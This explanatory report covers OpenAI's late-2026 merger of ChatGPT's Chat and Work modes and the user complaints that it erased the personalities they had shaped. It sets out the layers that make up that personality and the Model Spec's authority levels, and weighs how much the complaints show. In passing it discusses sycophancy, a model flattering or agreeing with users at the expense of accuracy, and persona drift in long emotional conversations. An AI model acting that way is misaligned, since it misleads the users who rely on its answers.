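# The November 2026 backlash over ChatGPT's personality in the merged Chat and Work experience

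## What were Chat and Work, and why did OpenAI merge them?

In late November 2026, OpenAI began to merge ChatGPT's two modes: Chat, where users exchange messages with the model, and Work, where ChatGPT carries out longer tasks using files, apps and the web. Many subscribers objected that they would reach usage limits sooner. Others said that the personality they had shaped in ChatGPT was gone.

### One job in three tools

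OpenAI offered Chat and Work alongside a third tool, Codex. To see how they differed, suppose a bakery owner wants to know which cakes to stop selling.

In Chat, the owner types in last month's sales and asks a question about them. ChatGPT replies, and the owner can follow up by asking whether a higher price might make the lemon tart worth keeping. The owner then does most of the resulting work by hand, such as writing a new price list or a note to the staff. OpenAI's help page from before the merger, *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, describes Chat as being for "fast, conversational assistance and everyday questions".

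Work is an agent, meaning that the model takes a series of steps towards a goal instead of stopping at a reply. Here the owner connects the folder of sales spreadsheets and the bakery's email account, then asks for a report on the weakest products and a revised price list. Work splits the job into steps, opens the files, does the sums and produces the finished documents, over several hours if necessary. The owner can watch, redirect it partway through and approve important actions before they happen. Work can also repeat the report every Monday. On the web or a phone, it runs on OpenAI's computers and cannot reach files on the owner's machine. In the desktop app, it can reach them with permission.

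Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. The owner, or more likely a friend who programs, would use it to write a small program that reads the till's records each night and flags the slow sellers. Codex writes the code, runs tests on it and shows the changes for review. Codex keeps its own history, whereas the desktop app lists Chat and Work conversations together. Work uses Codex technology, and The Decoder called it "likely a rebrand of the coding tool for knowledge work" in *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*.

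Access to the tools depended on the plan. Individuals could use ChatGPT on the Free plan or pay for Go, Plus or Pro. Pro had three tiers, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, each named after its monthly price in dollars. OpenAI introduced Pro 500 on 29 September, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Organisations bought Business or Enterprise, and educational institutions bought Edu. Every plan included Chat. Work required a paid plan on the web and on phones, but when Work came out, the desktop app offered all three tools on every plan, including Free.

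### From the July launch to the first merged accounts

OpenAI was already planning to combine its tools before Work existed. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and president, had run the company's products on an interim basis since early April 2026, and a reorganisation then made the role permanent. In an internal memo quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, he wrote that OpenAI would turn ChatGPT and Codex into "one unified agentic experience for all". *Chat is dead* (Ars Technica, 8 June 2026) reported that the company was preparing ChatGPT's biggest overhaul since its launch, a "superapp" that would include coding tools and agents.

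OpenAI launched Work on 9 July. Its announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes Work as an agent for spreadsheets, slides, documents and web apps, running on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released the same day. Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got it first on the web and on phones, and Plus and Business users were due to follow within days. OpenAI also folded the separate Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app and renamed the older desktop app ChatGPT Classic. Webrazzi's *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026) gives 30 January 2027 as the retirement date for ChatGPT Classic.

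The new desktop app confused people, especially those who only wanted to keep chatting. 9to5Mac reported in *OpenAI president admits new ChatGPT desktop app is 'kind of a mess'* that some could not find their old conversations. OpenAI responded by adding separate Chat and Work tabs at the top of the window and a side menu for switching between ChatGPT and Codex. This made the app easier to navigate, though 9to5Mac still found it "somewhat convoluted".

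"It's kind of a mess," Brockman said when the journalist Joanna Stern put the complaint to him in a video interview. "We agree." He explained that OpenAI had hoped to launch with no tabs but needed to put something out and collect feedback. By the end of the year, he said, "there should be no Work tab", because its functions would have blended into ChatGPT. *OpenAI змінить ChatGPT після хвилі критики користувачів* (InternetUA, 2026) reported the statement on 30 July. The merger that drew complaints in November was therefore partly OpenAI's response to complaints it had received in July, but only partly, because Brockman's memo had set out the goal before anyone outside the company saw the tabs.

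Many users could ignore the tabs over the summer, but in September the choice of tab began to determine which models they could use. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Axios wrote that it brought agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Work and Codex. Their best option in Chat was still GPT-5.6 Sol, and they needed a Pro plan to use Astra there (Notebookcheck, *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*). On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Work and Codex, but not to Chat.

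A day later Graham Barlow, a technology journalist, described how this looked to an ordinary user in TechRadar's *ChatGPT got GPT-6, but you can't use it in Chat*. Barlow had ignored the slider for switching between Chat and Work because Chat did nearly everything he wanted, but now the newest model was available in Work and not in Chat.

The gap lasted about two weeks for most subscribers. On 7 October OpenAI brought GPT-6 to the Chat tab, with Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise and, from the next day, Luna for Free and Go. (OpenAI's help page on Work and Codex still listed both models as unavailable in regular conversations, probably a leftover from September.) Chat was also gaining some of Work's abilities. GPT-6 Pro was the version of Astra that Pro subscribers could use in Chat. On 16 October OpenAI made it better at using plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other software, and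 let it run several agents in parallel on parts of one task. By then a Pro subscriber could hand over a fairly involved job without opening the Work tab, and the difference between the two modes had become hard to explain.

OpenAI announced the merger by email at the start of November, and the technology press reported it on 2 November. *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026) quotes OpenAI telling users that the merged experience would let them go "from exploring an idea to having ChatGPT carry it through". OpenAI said they could bring in files and plugins, have ChatGPT build a website, create a presentation or do things for them on the web, and review and guide the work as it went. The bakery's owner could ask about the lemon tart and then ask for the new price list in the same place. Codex would stay a separate experience in the desktop app but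 share a single usage allowance with Work and the more advanced chats.

On 24 November, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote on X that the company was starting to introduce the merged experience to a small group of Pro users, to gather feedback before extending it to more people. The timing fitted Brockman's deadline, and a wider release was to follow in December. OpenAI also released the GPT-6.2 models and redesigned the mobile app at around the same time, so users who noticed something different about ChatGPT that month could easily have attributed it to the wrong change.

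Press reports disagree about Sottiaux's job. Sunil calls Sottiaux "product lead", while Punto Informatico, in *ChatGPT ha iniziato a unire Chat e Work, nonostante i feedback*, uses "engineering lead". Notebookcheck wrote that Sottiaux leads Codex, and in August Android Authority used "head of Codex and ChatGPT", which is the closest description. Sottiaux built up Codex as an engineer, and Brockman's reorganisation then added the core product for consumers, businesses and developers to Sottiaux's responsibilities. The announcement therefore came from the person in charge of both halves of the merger.

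### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI publicly justified the merger largely on convenience, since people would no longer have to decide before typing whether they had a question or a task. On 2 November, *OpenAI is Planning to Unify ChatGPT's Chat and Work Tabs* (Giret, 2026) described the plan as a way to simplify the app's design, and *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* (Mangalam, 2026) said users could ask questions and get things done without switching tabs. This reason is easy to believe after July, when OpenAI tried hiding the ordinary chats and then tried putting tabs on top, and neither worked well.

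Brockman also had a larger aim. He told Stern that many people could be getting far more value from AI, and that he wanted agents to reach "mass consumer scale". He cited Codex as evidence that the approach was working, since it had gone from 5 million to 10 million users within days of joining the ChatGPT app. Stern asked whether that was simply the result of "shoehorning" Codex into an app people already had. Brockman conceded that lots of people were coming in that way and said that bringing them in was the point. His answer makes the growth weaker evidence, because a tool added to one of the world's most popular apps will gain users in its first week even if they weren't looking for it.

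OpenAI expressed a similar ambition in its July launch post, where it called Work a first step towards a ChatGPT that goes beyond answering questions and helps people turn their ideas into reality. In that view, conversation is where a task begins. People who use ChatGPT mainly to talk gain much less from the merger than people who keep moving between talk and tasks, and nothing in the November email, as Sunil quoted it, was addressed to those who mainly talk.

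### The reasons commentators inferred

Some observers thought OpenAI was copying Anthropic, its main rival. Anthropic had merged the chat mode of its assistant Claude with Cowork, its agent for office tasks, on 17 September, as TestingCatalog reported in *Claude merges Cowork and chat into one experience* (2026). When OpenAI's plan came out six weeks later, Erard (2026) reported it under the headline *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave* ("ChatGPT copies Claude with a key change"). OpenAI did not get the idea from Anthropic's merger, because Brockman had already promised in July to end the Work tab, but seeing a competitor merge first may have led OpenAI to move faster. The charge of copying is more plausible for Work itself, whose launch The Decoder compared to Anthropic's earlier step from Claude Code, a coding agent, to Cowork.

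Others suspected that OpenAI wanted to save computing power. Sunil cited rising infrastructure costs and growing demand for more capable models as context for the merger. Punto Informatico said more bluntly that OpenAI wanted to lighten the load on its data centres and earn more from subscriptions. A shared allowance is a plausible way to save computing power. Before the merger, according to OpenAI's guide to Astra usage, GPT-6 Pro in Chat had message limits separate from the allowance for Work and Codex, so a subscriber could use up one and still have the other. With a shared allowance, long sessions in one leave less for the other. Sottiaux had already linked limits to computing in August, when OpenAI brought back a five-hour cap on Work and Codex for Plus subscribers. Android Authority reported that the cap would help the company manage its computing resources.

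But joining the tabs does not save computing power by itself, and it may well use more, because people who used to ask short questions may start handing over long tasks, which take more computing. On 29 October, days before news of the merger, OpenAI also doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500 and cancelled a planned cut to Pro 200. It would hardly have done that if its only goal were to ration computing, unless it meant the increase to make the coming changes easier to accept. Saving computing power therefore explains the shared allowance much better than it explains the merged interface, and OpenAI could have introduced either one without the other.

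Revenue is the best-sourced motive, though the sourcing concerns the wider overhaul rather than the November merger. Citing more than a dozen current and former employees, Ars Technica reported in June that executives believed the products they were adding to ChatGPT would bring in more money ahead of a planned stock market listing. It also reported that the company was moving resources towards business customers and competition with Anthropic. Punto Informatico cited no inside source for its claim about subscriptions, but a usage limit can lead directly to a sale. 9to5Mac noted in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that a Plus subscriber who reached a limit in August could wait for the reset or buy extra credits. At that time, this choice arose only in Work and Codex. Under the shared allowance, a long conversation with one of the advanced models also brings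 a user closer to the limit.

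## What gives ChatGPT a personality, and which parts can a user shape?

ChatGPT's tone comes partly from how OpenAI trained the model and partly from text sent to the model with each message. OpenAI writes some of that text, users can write some, and ChatGPT draws the rest from earlier conversations.

The text matters because the model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time a user sends a message, ChatGPT's software puts together one long document for the model to continue. It contains, roughly in this order, OpenAI's system instructions, the user's settings and any remembered details, the conversation so far, and the new message. ChatGPT therefore rebuilds its personality at every message, even though that personality may seem to have been there for months.

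Seven layers contribute to it, and they fare differently when OpenAI replaces one model with another:

| Layer | Who controls it | Where it is kept | When OpenAI replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI | In the model itself | It goes with the old model |
| System instructions | OpenAI | With OpenAI, normally unseen by the user | OpenAI may rewrite them |
| Presets and sliders | OpenAI writes them and the user chooses | Account settings | The choice stays, but the new model may act on it differently |
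| Custom instructions | The user | Account settings | The wording stays |
| Memory | The user and ChatGPT | The account | It stays, though its contents keep changing |
| Project instructions | The user | The project | The wording stays |
| Current conversation | The user and ChatGPT | Chat history | The new model picks up where the old one stopped |

### What OpenAI sets

Training gives the model its habits of speech. OpenAI first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, then trains it further on how an assistant should answer. This produces a set of numbers, called weights, that ChatGPT users cannot edit. OpenAI does not fully control them either. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company lists personality among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques and acknowledges that training can teach a model things OpenAI never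 intended.

ChatGPT's default personality changed several times in the first half of 2026, even for users who never opened the settings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to its Instant models, which answer quickly without long reasoning. In February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-5.3 Instant followed in March with fewer caveats, and two weeks later OpenAI cut back its teasers, such as "You'll never believe…". In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant less prone to long replies full of bullet points. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, conversations that people had started with it continued on newer models.

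OpenAI can change system instructions much faster than it can retrain a model. In January it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational through what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update" ("system prompt" is another name for system instructions). OpenAI can also give each mode its own instructions. For example, an agent that opens files and sends emails needs instructions about when to stop and ask for approval, which a model that only answers questions doesn't need. OpenAI has promised never to use system instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose, but that promise doesn't cover tone.

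### What the user sets

The simplest setting is a preset personality, which a user picks under "Base style and tone". In June 2026, OpenAI's help page listed seven: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The choice applies to old conversations as well as new ones.

OpenAI shows how ChatGPT's styles differ by answering the same questions in each one. In one example, a user whose message was read an hour ago but not answered asks whether they are overthinking it. The Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly one begins, "Probably. But that's not a moral failing". The Cynical one includes the remark that people ignore their own laundry for longer than that. All three give much the same advice, that an hour means very little.

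Users can then adjust traits that OpenAI calls characteristics. They can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists each to More, Default or Less. OpenAI added these settings in December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that turning warmth down should make the wording more neutral without making the answer shorter or less complete. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style.

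Presets affect how ChatGPT talks to the user, but not everything it writes. OpenAI says that if someone who has chosen Friendly asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, the code will not have Friendly's conversational style. Emails, social media posts and résumés likewise follow the request and its context.

Custom instructions let users describe what they want in their own words. They work on every plan and have a limit of 1,500 characters, or around 250 words, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. They are probably the most durable part of a personality that a user has shaped, since the user can read them, copy them and paste them back. OpenAI says in one place on the help page that edits apply immediately to existing conversations, but in another that they apply only to future ones.

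### What builds up through use

Unlike custom instructions, which the user writes, memory can include details that came up in passing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that when memory is on, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saved because they seemed useful. ChatGPT stores them separately from chats, so they can outlast the conversation they came from.

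The information ChatGPT takes from past chats is less stable. OpenAI says this information can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember, and that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. A newer version, "improved memory", replaces the older list of separate items with a broad summary of the user that it keeps updating.

Part of the personality a user has shaped can disappear without anyone changing a setting. A running joke may appear in dozens of old conversations without ever becoming a saved memory, and it will then come up only if ChatGPT retrieves it. Under a reply, users can sometimes see a list of the sources ChatGPT drew on, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the response, so the user may have no way to find out what went missing.

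A project is a folder of related chats and files, and its owner can write instructions that apply only inside it. If the owner chooses project-only memory, chats in the project can refer to one another but not to anything outside, and outside chats cannot refer to them. A user who spent months shaping ChatGPT's voice in such a project probably won't find it in an ordinary chat.

The current conversation has the most immediate effect. The model's earlier replies are part of its input, and it tends to continue in the same manner, so after ten teasing answers another is more likely. A new chat doesn't include those replies, so the tone is lost unless memory or custom instructions restore it.

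### What happens when the layers conflict

OpenAI's rules for settling conflicts between instructions are in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Every instruction has one of five levels of authority. In the order OpenAI adopted in September 2025, they are Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline.

Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System instructions come from OpenAI, and developer instructions come from companies that build products on its models. The User level covers the user's requests and some defaults in the Spec, such as truthfulness, that a user can change only by asking explicitly. Guidelines are weaker defaults that the model can drop in response to a hint. In OpenAI's two examples, the safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request to be roasted generally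 overrides the default against abuse.

Tone and style are at the Guideline level, so users can shape them easily. Someone who writes short, joking messages may get short, joking replies without asking for them. Objectivity is one level up, and OpenAI does not want it to "quietly drift based on vibes". In principle, then, a user can make ChatGPT warmer just by being warm, but cannot make it more agreeable about the facts that way. That distinction should keep a shaped personality from turning into sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It is hard for the model to maintain because warmth and agreement often come together in ordinary conversation.

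Under the current Spec, a preference that the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). If the bakery owner has asked for plain prose in custom instructions, but ChatGPT infers from memory that the owner likes tables because the owner requested several in May, the owner should get prose. If the owner then asks for a table, both instructions come from the same person, and the sensible reading is that the newer one applies to that reply.

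Presets are harder to rank by authority. In practice they work as weak defaults, even though OpenAI writes them. OpenAI says that a conflicting saved memory may override a preset or reduce its visible traits, and that instructions given during a conversation can do the same.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, less than four weeks before the first Pro users received the merged experience, OpenAI published a new version of the Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

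OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. The model's style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An earlier version of the Model Spec included a section on formatting and delivery and another called "Be approachable", which OpenAI said set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Objectivity remained a stronger default. Users can still ask the model to take a side, but it should not take one based on a guess about what they want to hear, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

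The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he objected to what OpenAI had counted as style. "Love humanity" and "be curious" had each been a whole section, and OpenAI cut both back in the same round of cuts. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," Mowshowitz wrote. OpenAI's own ranking supports this objection, because it had placed both sections at the User level, above tone and style.

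The revision probably helps people who have told ChatGPT how they want it to talk, because the model now has fewer prescribed habits that could conflict with their instructions. It offers less to people who liked the default personality and never wrote any instructions, because they have nothing in place to preserve it.

New rules on context could also limit how far a tone spreads. KIberblick reports that the model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and should not bring up remembered details merely because they are available. If someone asks once for a playful voice, the model should therefore not carry it into other chats. The Spec also requires the model to answer fully and accurately when a user asks how it used their context.

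None of this shows that ChatGPT itself changed on 29 October. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and had explained in March that it usually writes the document to be up to three months ahead of them. The revision didn't alter anyone's settings either, because the Spec covers only the model, while custom instructions and memory are features of the product.

### A constructed example: the lemon tart

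The following replies are invented to show what each layer contributes. The bakery's owner, Mags, asks, "Should I drop the lemon tart?" Her custom instructions tell ChatGPT to call her Mags, be blunt and tease her a little. Its memory includes the tart's sales, that her sister Ruth invented the recipe, and that the price of the éclairs went up last spring. She has used the same model for months.

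With everything in place, ChatGPT answers: "No, Mags. It sells eleven a day, and you'd be sacking Ruth's recipe to get out of zesting lemons. Put the price up and see if anyone flinches. Nobody did over the éclairs."

Mags deletes her custom instructions and asks again in a new chat. "I'd keep it for now," ChatGPT replies. "It still sells about eleven a day, and I know it's Ruth's recipe. The éclairs did fine after you raised the price, so you could try that first." The reply no longer teases her, but it still seems to draw on information about her.

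Next she turns memory off, and ChatGPT replies, "That depends on how well it sells and what it costs to make. If it's still earning its place, you could try a higher price before dropping it. Do you have last month's figures?" This is reasonable advice for any baker. The easy, chatty manner is still there because it comes from the model.

Finally, OpenAI replaces the model, and ChatGPT answers, "Compare the tart's profit with that of your other cakes. If it is among the weakest, test a higher price for two weeks before deciding." The advice is nearly the same as in the first answer, but nothing in the reply would remind Mags of the ChatGPT she was used to.

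Suppose Mags restores her instructions and memory but cannot get the old model back. The new one might say: "Keep it, Mags. Ruth's recipe sells eleven a day. Raise the price, as you did with the éclairs, and stop looking for excuses not to zest." The reply uses her name and history and teases her, so every setting is working. Mags may still feel that something is off, perhaps because the joke now sounds like ChatGPT following an instruction. She can try rewriting her instructions, but the old model's way of being funny isn't stored in any setting.

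Anyone can run part of this test on their own account. ChatGPT has temporary chats, which do not add to memory, and before starting one a user can select "Unpersonalized" to leave out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. OpenAI says the choice is fixed once the conversation begins. Asking the same question in a personalised chat and an unpersonalised one gives only a rough idea of how much of the familiar tone comes from those layers, because the same model can word its answer differently each time.

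### How stable is a model's persona?

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025) identified patterns of activity inside two small, openly available models that corresponded to traits such as sycophancy. They did not study ChatGPT. When they trained the models further on new data, the models' behaviour changed, sometimes in unintended ways, and the changes closely tracked shifts along those patterns. A company that retrains a model to improve one thing may therefore also change its personality.

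A model's persona can also shift during a conversation, without further training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher, Michala et al., 2026) found that models kept to their usual assistant character in coding tasks but tended to drift from it when a user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, people who use it for long personal conversations may grow attached to a manner that has drifted some way from the default. The users who care most about that tone would then be the least likely to get it back in a new chat.

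### Which settings apply in Work?

OpenAI does not say clearly whether the settings that shape ChatGPT's personality also apply in Work. Its help pages on memory and characteristics, both updated after Work launched in July, refer to "chats" and do not mention Work. The June versions of its pages on presets and custom instructions do not mention Work either, but they predate it, so the omission is not evidence either way.

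There is some reason to expect the settings to carry over. When OpenAI introduced account switching on 30 October, it described memory and settings as belonging to the account, and the desktop app already listed Chat and Work conversations together. It would be odd if a user's standing instructions applied to some conversations in that list but not others. Still, this is an inference, and a user who found ChatGPT more businesslike in Work could not tell from these help pages whether it was ignoring their settings or following them in a different voice.

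Chat and Work ran on different models that autumn, even after GPT-6 reached Chat. By the end of October, OpenAI was giving Plus subscribers GPT-6 Sol in Chat and had begun offering them GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in Work. A user with identical settings in both tabs might still have noticed a difference in tone.

The presets, if they apply in Work at all, also don't shape the reports, slides and emails that make up much of its output. If Mags chose Cynical and asked Work for a new price list, she would presumably get an ordinary one, with any sarcasm only in the message that came with it.

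## What did users say they had lost?

The claim that the merger destroyed people's ChatGPT personalities rests largely on one sentence from an unnamed user, which TechRadar used in a headline in late November 2026: "Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone". In the same headline, TechRadar told readers to get ready for a major change in December that "some users are already dreading". A later headline on the article used a different user quote: "So many of us DON'T want this!"

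### How much the headline establishes

The headline shows little more than that a user had put effort into ChatGPT's personality and felt that none of it was left. It doesn't show where the user wrote, which plan or model they had, or what ChatGPT's replies looked like before and after.

It is also unclear whether the user had tried the merged experience. "Completely gone" suggests that the change had already happened, but the user's dread suggests that it was still to come. OpenAI had begun giving the merged experience to a small group of Pro subscribers on 24 November, and the Hindi-language news site Jagran still described it as a test with selected Pro users. If the user was in that group, they had used it for less than a week when TechRadar published the article.

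A user could also have written the same sentence about a real loss that the merger didn't cause. They may have noticed a change in tone after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and blamed the merger, which was in the news that week. Or they may have opened the existing Work tab, failed to find the voice they knew from Chat, and assumed that the merged experience would be the same.

The words "worked hard to craft" suggest a personality the user had shaped, not the default one, but "gone" could mean several things. If it happened to Mags, the baker who had told ChatGPT to be blunt and tease her, she might find her custom instructions missing from her settings. The instructions might still be there but have no effect on the replies. Or ChatGPT might tease her as instructed, but in a way she no longer found funny. The headline fits both the first case, which OpenAI could probably fix by restoring the text,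 and the last, which might not be fixable.

The later quotation is easier to interpret but is weaker evidence. The user opposes the change, presumably the merger, but may not have tried it. "So many of us" is that user's impression of how many people agreed.

TechRadar had already quoted an angry user in a headline when it covered the new limits, in *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. Editors tend to pick the most forceful quote they have for a headline, so this one is a poor guide to how strongly other users felt, let alone how many were angry.

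### Who else objected, and had they tried it?

*OpenAI将Chat、Work与Codex额度合并* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes several other users in enough detail to compare them. It appeared on 26 November, two days after the test began.

| User | Where they wrote | Had they used the merged experience? | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user in TechRadar's first headline | Not given | Unclear | The personality they had crafted was gone |
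| The user in TechRadar's later headline | Not given | Unclear | Many users did not want the change |
| A Plus subscriber who writes fiction | OpenAI's developer forum | Almost certainly not, because the test was for Pro users | They would pay more to keep the existing chat experience |
| A subscriber of more than two years who spends up to eight hours a day in ChatGPT | Online; the article does not specify the site | No, they were waiting for the change to reach their account | They had bought a Google AI plan and would cancel ChatGPT when it did |
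| A Codex user | Reddit's Codex community | Apparently not, because they could still use Chat separately | They subscribed mainly because Chat still worked when Codex was down to its last 1% |
| Peter Yang, who writes about technology | X | Not stated | The two modes should never have been separate |

The fiction writer comes closest to the complaint in TechRadar's headline. They had long used ChatGPT for novels, and objected to the plan's shared allowance and its automatic routing of tasks, in which ChatGPT would decide how to handle a request. Routing could matter to a novelist who asks for the next scene in the middle of a conversation, and who may want the same collaborator to carry on rather than an agent to produce a document. But the writer was objecting in advance, and 虎嗅网 does not report any complaint from them that ChatGPT's prose or manner had already changed.

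The other two critics in that article were worried about usage allowances, as were the heavy users in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026). A threat to cancel over the merger may therefore not be a complaint about how ChatGPT talks.

Much of the opposition also began before anyone outside OpenAI could have tried the merged experience. When the test began, three weeks after the announcement, Punto Informatico wrote in its headline that the company was going ahead despite the feedback. People who objected during those three weeks were predicting a loss of personality, not reporting one, though their predictions could be well founded, particularly if they knew both tabs well.

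### Tone, memory and creative voice

Most of the complaints about the merger were not about personality as OpenAI defines it, "the style and tone ChatGPT uses when responding to you". But users can also use the word to include what ChatGPT remembers about them and whether it feels like the same partner from week to week.

Months before the merger, a user on OpenAI's community forum made a much more specific complaint about tone than the one TechRadar quoted. In *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, the user named the model, dated the change to 28 May and called the new tone "corporate, repetitive, and robotic", citing heavy hedging, needless disclaimers, and stock phrases such as "I understand why you think that way…". OpenAI could check a complaint like that by comparing replies from before and after the date. The post also shows that people were complaining about a spoiled tone before Chat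 and Work became separate tabs.

That user also disliked the warmth in the new replies, calling it forced. Warmth is hard to measure from complaints because one person may say ChatGPT has gone cold when it stops offering sympathy, while another finds the sympathy patronising. OpenAI could therefore lose some users by making ChatGPT warmer.

Users did complain about warmth and remembered preferences in late November, but in connection with GPT-6.2. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that some users found replies less personal because ChatGPT had stopped using their names.

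Other users had lost an easy way to return to old conversations. In *Time to say goodbye*, a professional user complained on the forum that OpenAI's new Mac app felt like "ChatGPT without the Chat". They had organised their work in conversations that they returned to weeks later, and now found those conversations harder to find and resume. This navigation problem can also affect tone, because a user who cannot find an old thread and starts a new one may get a more generic voice. To the user, that could look as if OpenAI had changed the personality.

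Of these users, only the fiction writer complained about the merger's effect on creative work. None of them mentioned role-play, or said that the merger had made ChatGPT less funny or changed the length or formatting of its replies. TechRadar's user may have had any of these in mind, since "every bit of personality" could include them all.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study which found that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the finding probably applies best to the minority who use it for company. It is a reason to believe the user in TechRadar's headline about how the change felt, but it doesn't show what had changed or how many others felt the same.

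### Users who wanted the two together

Peter Yang disagreed with the merger's critics and was surprised that there were so many of them, which is some evidence that the opposition was easy to see on X. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, replied to Yang that it all came down to tokens. If Steinberger was right, many of the critics would have accepted a merged interface that left their allowances unchanged.

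Some users had asked for something similar before the test. In *Merge Codex & ChatGPT into a Unified AI Workspace*, one forum user complained that ChatGPT was fragmented across the desktop app, the website and Codex. They wanted to move between conversation and coding without changing tools or losing context. For a user like this, keeping the modes apart also meant losing what ChatGPT knew about the work in progress.

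Another forum post, *Feature Request*, supported bringing ChatGPT, Work and Codex into one desktop app but said that OpenAI had confused talking with carrying out tasks. It proposed a chat panel that would stay open on the right of the screen while the agents worked in the centre. Users would then have kept a recognisable place for conversation, which the merged experience seemed likely to remove, and would not have had to choose a tab first.

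These users were all judging an idea or an earlier version of the app, so their support is no better as evidence about tone than the fiction writer's opposition. The most useful accounts would come from Pro subscribers who received the merged experience and noticed no difference in how ChatGPT talked to them. They are also the least likely to post, because few people go online to report that nothing has changed.

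### How many people complained?

Nobody has published a count of people who lost a personality in the merged experience. The largest figure in the coverage is the number of comments on a post against the merger in Reddit's Codex community, which had passed 300 by 26 November, according to 虎嗅网. The number of comments doesn't show how many people objected, since one person can write several and some may have defended OpenAI. The community also consists largely of people who use ChatGPT's coding agent. They had an obvious reason to care about allowances, and were perhaps less likely than most users to have spent months shaping a voice.

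Other forums lean the opposite way. Some of the posts about missing names that Keverenge linked to came from the Reddit communities ChatGPTcomplaints and MyBoyfriendIsAI, which probably attract unhappy users and emotionally attached ones. Users also had reason to think that protest worked, because OpenAI had brought back GPT-4o after complaints in 2025. The posts may still be sincere, but their number depends on where a journalist looks and how motivated the unhappy users are.

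Even an accurate count of complaints would mean little without a count of how many complainants had access to the merged experience. Suppose OpenAI gave it to 10,000 Pro subscribers, and 100 people then posted that their ChatGPT had lost its personality. If all 100 were in the test, and one in ten unhappy testers posted, then about 1,000 testers were unhappy, or 10%. If only 10 were in the test and the other 90 had just read about the merger, the same reasoning would give 1%. The real figures are unknown, and OpenAI has described its test group only as small.

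To show that the backlash over personality was widespread, someone would need to survey a representative sample of the people who had the merged experience, including those who never post about ChatGPT, and ask about tone separately from limits and navigation. OpenAI could also check whether testers rewrote their custom instructions, gave replies poor ratings or cancelled more often than Pro subscribers outside the test. It would be easier to show that many people feared losing a personality, since that would take only an ordinary survey of subscribers.

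Finding out whether the merger changed ChatGPT's tone would take a direct comparison. If Mags were a Pro subscriber, she could save ChatGPT's answers to twenty questions in the old Chat tab, then ask the same questions in the merged experience with the same model and instructions. She would need to ask each question several times, because the wording normally varies. A friend who didn't know which answers were new could then judge which sounded more like the ChatGPT Mags knew. Nobody has published such a comparison.

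Some users insisted that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever. For *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* ("glaze" is slang for flatter), a TechRadar writer tried five ways of getting it to flatter and agree, and reported that the results didn't match the complaints. Five tests by one person can't prove those users wrong, since ChatGPT may well have behaved differently with their settings and histories, but they did give readers some evidence to weigh against the complaints. A more careful test would be worth doing for the complaint about losing "every bit of personality", because without one, nobody could tell whether that user was right about the cause.

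## How might the merger change the way ChatGPT talks?

ChatGPT's familiar personality could have disappeared in late November for at least five reasons. The merged experience might use instructions written for Work. ChatGPT might be using a different model. The user's settings might not be reaching the model. OpenAI might have changed the default style for everyone, or the app might have a fault. All five could look the same to the user, and some have nothing to do with the merger.

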